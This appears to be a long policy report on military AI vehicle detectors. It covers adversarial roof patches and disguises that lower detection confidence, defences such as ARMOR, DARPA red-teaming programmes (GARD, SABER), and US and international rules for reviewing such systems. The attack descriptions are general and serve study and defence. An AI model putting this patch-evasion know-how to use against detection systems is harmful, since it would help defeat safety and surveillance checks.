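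Covering every position takes 63 rows of 63 squares, or 3,969 copies. A processor that handles 30 pictures a second would need more than two minutes per frame. Developers can reduce the number with larger or better-placed masks, but a ten-metre truck filmed at 25 centimetres per pixel is only 40 pixels long, so a 20-pixel mask hides half of it and a larger one might hide it all. The proof covers only vehicles that the detector can still recognise when partly hidden, and there may be few of those in images taken from high above.

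An attacker can break the assumption of a single patch of limited size by using two patches or a bigger one. Wang and colleagues say that ObjectSeeker, a defence based on masking, fails in both cases. They also tested randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and combines the results. It can require thousands of runs per frame, and its proof covers small changes spread over the picture, not a bright patch in one place. Detection confidence for the cars fell to 0.46 when they carried a patch of random colours that had not been optimised to fool a detector.

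This kind of guarantee also does not protect against false alarms. The software accepts a box from any copy, so a patch designed to create false boxes needs to work on only one of thousands of copies.

### ARMOR and scarce training data

Wang and colleagues designed their defence, ARMOR, to cope with a shortage of labelled pictures. Raw aerial video is plentiful, but camera height, angle and light differ from site to site, and someone must draw the bounding boxes by hand. Their main experiment used 843 pictures of the side street that Du and colleagues had filmed, 780 for training and the last 63 for testing.

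ARMOR first fine-tunes the detector normally. It then blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and places a square of random colours on each car, so the detector cannot rely on the road and must recognise cars with part of the roof covered. The random squares avoid the computationally heavy inner search that adversarial training uses to produce its patches. The last phase adds images with their normal backgrounds to the training set.

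The last phase is necessary because a detector trained only on blacked-out pictures tends to treat anything that isn't black as a car. Without this phase, false alarms reduced average precision on ordinary pictures to 64 percent. Adding it restored average precision to 100 percent and slightly raised confidence under the strongest kind of attack, from 0.59 to 0.62.

The table gives the average detection confidence for the cars. The attacker computed the printed patch in the last column without knowing about the defence.

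| Detector | No patch | Digital patch, defence unknown to attacker | Digital patch, defence known to attacker | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this street | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The best of the other defences scored 0.48 when the attacker did not know the defence and 0.30 in the harder test. For those defences, the team reused a patch computed against the fine-tuned detector alone, so a patch tailored to each one might have lowered their scores further.

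These averages include some missed cars. In the harder test, ARMOR's scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 around the average of 0.62. If they followed a bell curve, about 27 percent of the cars would score below a threshold of 0.5. Roughly half would score below it under the improved attack that lowered the average to 0.48.

ARMOR also worked on a collection of only 541 images taken from a moving drone above a crowded car park. A patch computed against the defence reduced the detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.71, compared with a drop from 0.94 to 0.43 with ordinary fine-tuning. On a much smaller detector of the kind that fits on a drone, a patch computed for the large detector reduced confidence from 0.66 to 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning but left it at 0.68 with ARMOR.

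ARMOR's main weakness was in detecting moving cars. The researchers could not safely drive real cars fast enough to blur in the picture, so they filmed three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors. Without patches, ARMOR's confidence in the toys was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. With printed patches, ARMOR's confidence was 0.59, compared with 0.23 for ordinary fine-tuning.

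The value of that trade depends on how many vehicles carry patches. ARMOR has the higher average confidence only if patches are on more than about 45 percent of the blurred toys, or more than about 10 percent of the real cars on the street. A force that watches moving convoys could therefore lose more from ARMOR than it gains, unless the few vehicles with patches are the launchers it most needs to find.

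The tests included no military vehicles, and the test pictures came from the same video feed as the training pictures, so near-perfect scores on ordinary data are unsurprising. The study is good evidence that low-effort changes to training can make a roof patch less effective at a known site. It provides little evidence of how well ARMOR would work over a new town or against a disguise that covers the whole vehicle.

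### Noticing an attack and fielding a fix

Since no defence stops every attack, a force also has to recover from the ones that succeed. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a cycle and estimate how long each part takes:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice that something is defeating the detector | Highly variable |
| Develop a software fix, a countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Send out the new software | Hours |
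| Train the people who use it | Weeks |

The case for replacing defeated detectors quickly draws on electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept inventing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat them. Both sides suffered repeated failures, and the advantage went to whichever side was quicker to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. On this view, an army can reasonably field a detector that it knows an enemy will sometimes defeat, provided it can replace the detector quickly.

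The comparison is weakest on the first step, noticing the attack. When British bombers dropped strips of metal foil over Hamburg in July 1943, false echoes filled the German radar screens, and the operators could see at once that something was wrong. When a detector misses a painted truck, the operator sees an ordinary picture of a road with no box marking the truck. RAND accepts that noticing depends on luck, on how often people make spot checks and on statistical alerts.

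The launcher example shows why this can be slow. Suppose the detector surveys 10,000 vehicles every day and a new disguise halves its recall, from 90 to 45 percent. The daily number of reports falls from 585 to 540, a drop that lighter traffic could also explain. If analysts also check 100 unmarked vehicles a day at random, they will find a missed launcher about every two days instead of every nine. They may need a week or more to be confident that the increase isn't due to chance.

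Statistical alerts may work best against crude attacks. When Zhang and colleagues plotted Chinese voice recordings by their main statistical features, clips with added static, lower volume or a reduced sampling rate formed separate groups. Clips altered by a computed attack were much harder to tell from normal ones.

RAND considers it "often trivial" to update a model against a specific attack once someone has noticed it. RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely after retraining on images with reflectors. In the field, a team needs labelled pictures of the new disguise and must check that the retrained model still finds everything it found before.

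Retraining may be getting faster. *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that retraining earlier self-driving ground vehicles for a new environment often took weeks, while the off-road vehicles in RACER, an American research programme, can adapt a model in about a day. That figure is for driving over unfamiliar ground, not for recognising targets that an adversary has disguised.

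How quickly a force must update its detector depends on how often the enemy changes its equipment's appearance. If the enemy repaints its launchers every 30 days, and the force takes five days to notice and ten to fix the model, the detector is unreliable half the time. If noticing takes 25 days, the fix arrives after the enemy has repainted again. In that case, more frequent spot checks would help far more than faster training.

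### From GARD to SABER

A force can find some weaknesses before an enemy uses them by using a red team, a group authorised to attack a system. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, at first concentrated on defences. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, produced public tools for testing defences. They include Armory, a testbed that runs standard attacks against a defence, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in everyday places. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started. These tools make laboratory results easier to compare, but they do not test a weapon in the field.

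DARPA opened a programme called SABER in March 2025 to test battlefield AI under attack. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, so the results might not carry over to military operations. DARPA's *SABER* web page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, told potential contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that red-team testing of AI under operational conditions did not exist.

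SABER's red team combines physical attacks, computed attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. Combining them matters because one attack can help another succeed. For example, jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, so nobody can correct the onboard detector when a printed pattern misleads it. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the links between them.

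DARPA's SABER plan has two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle by confusing its perception. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. The results therefore cover the effects of attacks on missions as well as on models. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must deal with several sensors at once, and its success also depends on degrading the decisions of a person supervising the system. The experiments also vary how much the attackers know about the system, from everything to almost nothing.

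DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*P · *P* + *θ*T · *T* + *θ*C · *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, rescaled so that they can be added to *P*. The three weights *θ* add up to one. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, *P* is 0.5, and if *T* and *C* are also 0.5, *R* is 2. If the red team slows the vehicle to five kilometres an hour with *T* and *C* unchanged, *R* rises by 20 percent to 2.4 with equal weights. The programme's target is an improvement of 20 percent by the third experiment and 40 percent by the fourth.

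The red team could also reach 2.4 by halving its costs without slowing the vehicle further. This matters because an enemy is more likely to use a low-cost attack, but a rising *R* does not by itself mean that the system is failing more often. Bastian's slides call 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk, but a lower value means higher risk, because 1/*R* falls as attacks become less costly and more damaging.

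DARPA put improving the tested systems outside SABER's scope, although the red team will share what it learns with their developers. Both exercises concern vehicles that navigate for themselves, so they will not measure how well a system like Maven finds launchers in surveillance video.

The defence company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, and more awards may follow, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the 24-month schedule began with that contract, the ground-vehicle exercise will run until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until late 2027. No results from either exercise appear to be public as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how the systems are doing, because SABER is classified at the secret level and its researchers need DARPA's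 approval to publish.

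## What safety reviews currently require

SABER is a research programme, and a detector can enter service without any similar process. The required reviews depend mainly on whether the detector counts as part of a weapon, so the same trained model can need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials on one drone but little more than a network-security check on another.

### Four kinds of review

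Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon that troops cannot direct at a specific military target is unlawful, so a detector's error rate matters legally when the detector aims the weapon. But Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, prescribes no test and does not require states to publish the findings of their legal reviews.

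The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military lawyers review new weapons under Pentagon directives for compliance with the law of war and other applicable law. Under either system, the lawyers depend on engineers for test results. A precision figure from a test set full of launchers would make the launcher detector look far more reliable to them than it would be in a real search.

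Few weapons need senior approval, in which top officials decide whether to build and field a weapon that selects its own targets.

Operational testing shows whether a system works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions. Federal law bars major weapon programmes from full-rate production until they complete it. The armed services run most of the tests, while the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plans for major programmes and independently evaluates the results.

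Before software can run on a military network, an official must also grant a security authorisation, usually called an authorisation to operate. The official examines evidence on access controls, encryption and known flaws, then formally accepts the remaining risk. This process can reduce the danger of stolen weights or altered updates. It does little against a pattern painted on a truck's roof to mislead the detector, because that attack does not require breaking into the system.

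### Senior approval under Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on weapons that select targets is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

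Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the fielding decision. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Before fielding, the programme must also have a way to monitor changes in the surroundings and the incoming data, which amounts to monitoring for distribution shift.

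Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this approval. The exemption also covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision, and non-lethal weapons that use no physical force and target only equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules.

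An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially", so one programme manager might seek a new review after retraining a detector on striped trucks while another treats the retraining as a routine update. If every retraining required a new review, each review could take longer than the enemy needs to repaint its vehicles.

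Little about these reviews is public. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to Breaking Defense. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) found no report that the US military had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it hadn't. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones.

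President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. No revised version appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

### One detector in three uses

The table shows which US reviews the launcher detector would need. Guidance after a lost link has two rows because the reviews needed depend on who chose the target.

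| Use | Legal review as a weapon | Senior approval | Testing under the directive | Security authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging images for analysts | Usually no | No | No | Yes |
| Ranking targets for a commander | Disputed | No | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon | Yes |
| Guiding a drone to a truck that an operator chose | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Letting a drone choose a truck by itself | Yes | Yes, twice | Yes | Yes |

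The directive does not apply when the detector only flags images, because it excludes unarmed aircraft and anything that is not a weapon system. Ordinary purchasing rules may still require some testing. Maven's new status as a program of record should bring it more firmly under those rules, but does not itself specify a test against disguised vehicles.

Software that ranks targets is harder to classify. The directive lists the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon as including finding targets, cueing them to operators and prioritizing them. Software that sends ranked coordinates to a rocket battery is therefore part of a weapon on a broad reading, and has to be tested as one, but is office software on a narrow reading. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote in July 2026, says that people still apply the category to the drone or munition that delivers the force, and argues that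 it should extend to the software that selects the targets. Lawyers also disagree about whether such software is a "means or method of warfare" under Article 36.

On both readings, a ranking tool does not need senior approval as long as a person selects each target. A commander who accepts a ranked list in a few seconds formally meets this condition. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Tan notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. The US government said in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

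If an operator draws a box around a truck and the drone keeps following it after the link fails, the drone is semi-autonomous, because the directive's definition includes terminal guidance to a target the operator has chosen. The definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so if the tracker switches to a different truck under a bridge, the error is a failure of a semi-autonomous weapon. It does not mean that the weapon needed approval as an autonomous one.

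A drone that loses its link and then searches the road for any launcher is autonomous, because the directive specifies that a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group. Tan describes a case in between, in which aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of tanks and a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack it 20 minutes later, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

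The first version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform be designed not to select new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this rule, so designers now have to infer much the same requirement from its definitions.

### Which rules require tests against deliberate attack

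The directive has the clearest requirement: evidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires the armed services to design AI that withstands adversarial attacks and spoofing, and its definition of failures includes those caused by decoys, jamming and supply-chain infiltration. These rules apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon, even if the weapon needs no senior approval.

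The review requirements leave the difficulty of the test undefined. The directive sets no minimum recall, does not specify how much the simulated enemy should know, and does not name adversarial patches or backdoors. A programme that hung nets on ten trucks could reasonably report that it had tested countermeasures, and so could one that gave a red team the detector's weights and a month to use them.

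The directive also gives more weight to wrong strikes than to misses. Under it, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A launcher that escapes detection because a printed pattern covers it is not an unintended engagement, so the miss matters under this rule only if it undermines those objectives.

For the image-flagging detector, the nearest equivalent is the operational test office's December 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems. The manual can apply to software that is not a weapon, but only in programmes the office oversees. In other programmes, security authorisation may be the only compulsory check that covers enemy attacks, and it covers only network intrusions.

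### A smaller test office and a board that can waive rules

In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Neither change removes a requirement to test, but they leave fewer independent people to notice when a test plan includes no attempt to fool the detector.

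Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 went further, putting test and evaluation, certification and authorisations to operate on a list of "blockers" to eliminate (Department of War, 2026). It states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also orders the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for new commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. The deadline applies more to general-purpose models, like those Vals AI tested, than to purpose-built detectors. One of the strategy's seven main projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

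The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and can waive any requirement not set by statute. That includes Directive 3000.09, the directives behind American legal reviews and much of the procedure for security authorisation, all of which are department policy. Operational testing of major programmes is required by statute, so the board cannot waive it.

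It is unclear how much of Directive 3000.09 the board can waive. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive the requirement for senior approval, and the January memo does not mention the directive. The board would have a stronger claim to waive the testing rules, because the directive does not specify who can waive them. No list of the board's waivers appears to be public.

Faster approval has remained a priority since then. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected memo meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons depend on detectors to find their targets. Those that defend a base under an operator's supervision were already exempt from senior approval.

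### The June 2026 presidential order

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which called for a new version of the directive, promotes faster adoption of AI and adds some security requirements. It covers AI in general, not only weapons, at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies. It therefore applies to the detector that flags images and to any detector the CIA uses.

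The order requires "rigorous" testing and security measures but sets no standard for either. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. That definition would cover a detector trained in the desert and sent to the Philippines. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to write standard methods for testing national-security AI and a baseline of security practices. They were to submit both for review before publication, and the testing methods may stay partly classified, so officials could have met the deadline even if no public version exists.

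Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is relevant to tampered updates and reflects the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The order replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum whose accompanying framework had set minimum risk-management practices for high-impact uses of AI.

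The order makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for compliance, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a separate June memorandum that specifies who is responsible for the cybersecurity of systems that handle classified information or support military missions.

### What Congress has put into law

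Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report and to write policies. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor, and to give the reason, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. The section also adds legal reviews to an existing report on autonomous weapons. It would not require the Barrier Removal Board to report a waiver of some other testing policy.

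The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the same act. One requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. Section 1512 orders a department-wide security policy that covers threats such as model tampering, model theft and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 orders a security framework for contractors that covers data poisoning. Sections 1512 and 1513 come closest to addressing the attacks on training data and weights, but neither requires a contractor to show that a detector can find a disguised truck.

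The Senate committee's version of the fiscal 2027 bill would write the directive's review process into law, which would remove it from the board's control. According to Liang, it would also set criteria for testing, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. Investigators at Barisha or Minab could have used such records. The bill would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that systems work against adaptive adversaries, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

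The looser House version tells the Pentagon to update its own policy. The House Armed Services Committee lists both a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Until Congress passes that text and the president signs it, the directive's approval process remains a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

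### Britain, NATO, China and Israel

Britain's rules depend less than American ones on whether a detector is part of a weapon. Its policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, so it covers all three uses of the launcher detector. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two phrases are about equally vague, and the important difference is in what the policies cover. Britain has also ratified Additional Protocol I, so it must carry out Article 36 reviews.

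NATO has no equivalent of senior approval. Its AI strategy commits members to principles that include reliability, with testing throughout a system's life, but each government reviews its own weapons. Article 36 binds most members, but not the United States or Turkey.

China joined the protocol in 1983 and has the same duty, but has published little about how it carries out reviews. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it proposed to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, wholly without human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations. Hardly any real weapon would meet all five conditions, and a targeting system that people can switch off would fall outside the ban.

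Israel has not joined the protocol, though it has said its military lawyers review new weapons. It describes its AI targeting systems as tools that help analysts. Under American definitions, such tools would also be exempt from senior approval.

### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The UN's New Agenda for Peace had called for governments to conclude a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

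Surveillance and decision-support tools will probably fall outside the new rules. The experts' working description in 2025 covered a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. That would include a drone that loses its link and then selects and attacks a truck, but not a detector that only flags images or a tool that ranks targets if a person orders each strike. Negotiators could still widen the scope, but they have struggled for years to agree on a definition even for weapons that fire by themselves.

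## The arguments for and against safety reviews

Almost everyone in the dispute over safety reviews accepts that detectors will sometimes fail, but they disagree about whether a review would find the failures before the enemy does and how much harm the delay would cause. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the Pentagon now treats barriers such as testing and security authorisation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to The Washington Times (2026). On that view, a slow review endangers troops, as a faulty weapon does.

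### One flaw in every copy

Copies of one detector will all return the same boxes and scores for the same blurred picture of a launcher, whereas human analysts will make different mistakes because their training and attention differ. A disguise that works against one drone will probably work against every drone running the same version, so an army that skips the safety review risks deploying the same weakness across its whole fleet.

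A backdoor in one weapon's detector may also affect other weapons, because developers often build several detectors from the same public model. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, proposes that every model carry a list of its pre-trained components. A force that found a backdoor in one detector could then look up which others might contain it.

The best reply is that shared software is also quick to repair. RAND estimated that sending out a fix takes hours, and no army could correct a bad habit in thousands of analysts that quickly. People can share a mistake too, as at Minab, where an old database entry misled everyone who relied on it. But repair starts only when somebody notices the flaw, so reviews are most valuable for flaws that users would not notice.

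### An enemy who searches for flaws

David Danks, then a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in an article for IEEE Spectrum that civilian developers might reasonably hope never to meet a crafted attack, because such attacks take careful work. Armed forces cannot, because their opponents have the time and ability to develop attacks, and commanders most want to send machines instead of soldiers into places the enemy controls. A detector could complete a year of exercises without showing the kind of failure an enemy would look for.

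One objection is that reviewers could spend months on exotic attacks that no enemy will use, and RAND's doubts about printed patches outdoors support it. This is a good reason to test nets, paint and decoys before computed patterns, but it does not justify testing only undisguised vehicles. Courtney warns that the Pentagon's testing manual and its new AI security rules are separate, so a system could be "operationally competent yet adversarially fragile". Directive 3000.09 partly closes this gap for weapons, but it remains wider for software that only informs decisions.

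### Who checks the developer's figures

A developer who wants a contract usually chooses the test images, the confidence threshold and the metric. In the launcher example, the same detector had 95 percent precision on one set of vehicles and 15 percent on another, so a company could truthfully advertise the higher figure. Courtney notes that, for this reason, the Pentagon's manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

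The armed service buying the weapon may not be neutral either, since it wants the weapon. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* feared that shrinking the Pentagon's operational test office would remove a critical independent check.

Hegseth's order to shrink the office called some of its work "redundant, nonessential". His AI strategy, published by the Department of War, offers a different check. Small teams compete, and future funding depends mainly on how much troops use each system and how it affects missions. This can work, as when analysts in Somalia abandoned Maven's flickering boxes without waiting for a test report. But usage is a poor measure of recall, because analysts won't reject a system over a launcher they never saw on the screen. Measuring the effect on missions also requires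 knowing which strikes used AI, and the Pentagon could not say which strikes in Iraq did.

The independent check has already become much weaker. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the cuts to the office that provides this check. GAO found that the number of programmes that office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons.

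GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but finds that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). If nobody has documented that a detector fails in snow, for example, commanders cannot plan around the problem and will discover it only in use.

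Outsiders can also check less. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), the test office removed all its public reports from its website, and two Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation. Keeping a detector's weaknesses secret has an obvious military purpose, but that would not justify withholding test results from the detector's own users.

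### Lives, secrets and trust

A detector's failure can kill people in a misidentified vehicle or leave an undetected launcher free to fire. A failure can also expose secrets, as happened with the reportedly unencrypted computer from the Zaporizhzhia attack. A basic security check before launch would have found that fault.

Commanders and crews may also stop trusting the tool. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that compressing evaluation to meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model, and then bypass it, if nobody has mapped how it fails. Their argument concerns general-purpose models, but the analysts in Somalia had already done the same with a detector.

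The Pentagon once made a similar case. Its responsible-AI policy was meant to speed adoption by overcoming users' hesitation, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, asked a related practical question in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*: "How confident am I that its results are useful and accurate?"

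Supporters of early fielding can answer that people come to trust a tool by seeing it work. The analysts in Somalia went back to Maven largely because of one detection rather than a certificate. But one detection is almost no evidence of a detector's error rate, and it can produce more trust than the detector deserves. A crew would learn more from a page of test results listing the conditions in which recall drops by half.

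### The cost of waiting

Hegseth told defence executives in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If a launcher destroys a convoy while a detector that would have found it is still in review, the delay contributed to the deaths in the convoy, but no accident report will include them. Officials also have a personal reason to be too cautious, because they can expect an inquiry if they approve a faulty weapon but rarely face one for delaying a good one.

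*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 article from George Washington University's law school, objects that Hegseth's AI strategy treats governance and speed as a zero-sum trade. Oversight then becomes something officials can negotiate away instead of the baseline.

The article also warns that the Pentagon is losing contracting staff through retirements, buyouts and job cuts. Officials are gaining the power to waive checks while the department loses people who can judge which are safe to waive. Jessica Tillipman of GW Law told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy does not mention compensating controls for waivers. For example, a detector that skips a range test might be restricted to flagging images until the test takes place.

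This critique is more convincing about who should grant waivers than about whether a particular delay is worthwhile, because better governance would not undo losses suffered during the delay, such as the convoy lost in week six. Hegseth's supporters can also point out that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements set by statute.

GAO's evidence on delay favours the critics of the strategy, at least for large weapons. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. An eight-week review is about 1 percent of that time. GAO links much of the delay on the Pentagon's fast-track route to unfinished technology. Of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when they entered.

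Detectors are software, however, and engineers can retrain one in days, so approval can take up most of the time before it is fielded. Courtney reports that security authorisations routinely take three to six months in all the services, and that the Army may need a separate one for each place it uses a model. Hegseth's complaint is well founded here. But authorisation covers network security and would not reveal that a camouflage net hides a launcher from the detector. A force could shorten the wait for authorisation, use some of the saved time to test the detector against disguise, and still field it sooner.

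Removing barriers has not been enough to produce results on schedule. Kane and Chaudhry consider many of the removals overdue, but they write that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

### What combat reveals

Test ranges are controlled settings where the testers know where the vehicles are and what colour they are, and nobody is shooting. Maven's algorithms for Ukraine improved once the team had pictures from the war. Hegseth's strategy makes such learning routine by giving AI to operators, collecting their feedback within days and updating it "faster than the enemy can adapt". He has also said the Pentagon is open to buying "the 85% solution" and improving it over time, according to Inside Defense's *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation*.

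Combat reveals faults that no tester would have thought of, but it is much less reliable at revealing missed targets. A crew usually does not know when its drone has flown past a disguised launcher, and an enemy who finds a weakness has good reason to keep it secret. A backdoor might stay hidden until the enemy uses it at a critical moment.

The 85 percent solution is also riskier for a detector than for most equipment. A truck with 85 percent of the planned range has a known limit, but if a detector finds 85 percent of launchers, the enemy can disguise every launcher to look like the ones it misses.

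Combat experience and testing work best together. Pictures from the front should go into the next test set, along with the disguises that crews have reported. Somebody has to label the failures, and a busy unit may not have time.

### Versions that expire and rivals who do not wait

A review examines one version of a model. If engineers retrain the detector on striped trucks a week later, the approved version is no longer in use, and the new one may no longer be able to find launchers in forests. Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete for general-purpose models, which change constantly. They contrast these models with older military AI that does one task and stays fixed. Detectors near the front increasingly fall between the two.

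Frequent changes to a system are a strong objection to a single long review at the start. But each change is another chance to introduce a fault, so they are a weak objection to testing in general. The answer is to make each test shorter and repeat it.

Competition with China and Russia adds pressure to hurry. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that the main dangers in buying weapons were once overspending and moving too fast, but that falling behind is now a far greater danger. It cites China's rapid production of missiles, ships and drones. An army that fields detectors early also gains footage, labelled examples and experienced crews, which a late starter cannot buy.

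A rival that rushes weapons into service gains an advantage only if they work. The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia killed three people but never reached its target. If the rival's detectors are fragile, its opponent may also be able to fool them with plywood. Starting to collect data early is a real advantage, but an army can gain much of it by recording and labelling video before any detector influences a strike.

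### The comparison with human analysts

A reviewer who demands perfection will reject a detector even if it does better than the people now doing the job. In *‘Let the AI do it’*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that machines can outperform human operators in some cases. Without automated detection, surveillance data often goes unexamined. Good Morning America (2026) quoted a complaint that the Pentagon collects more data than there are "trained eyeballs".

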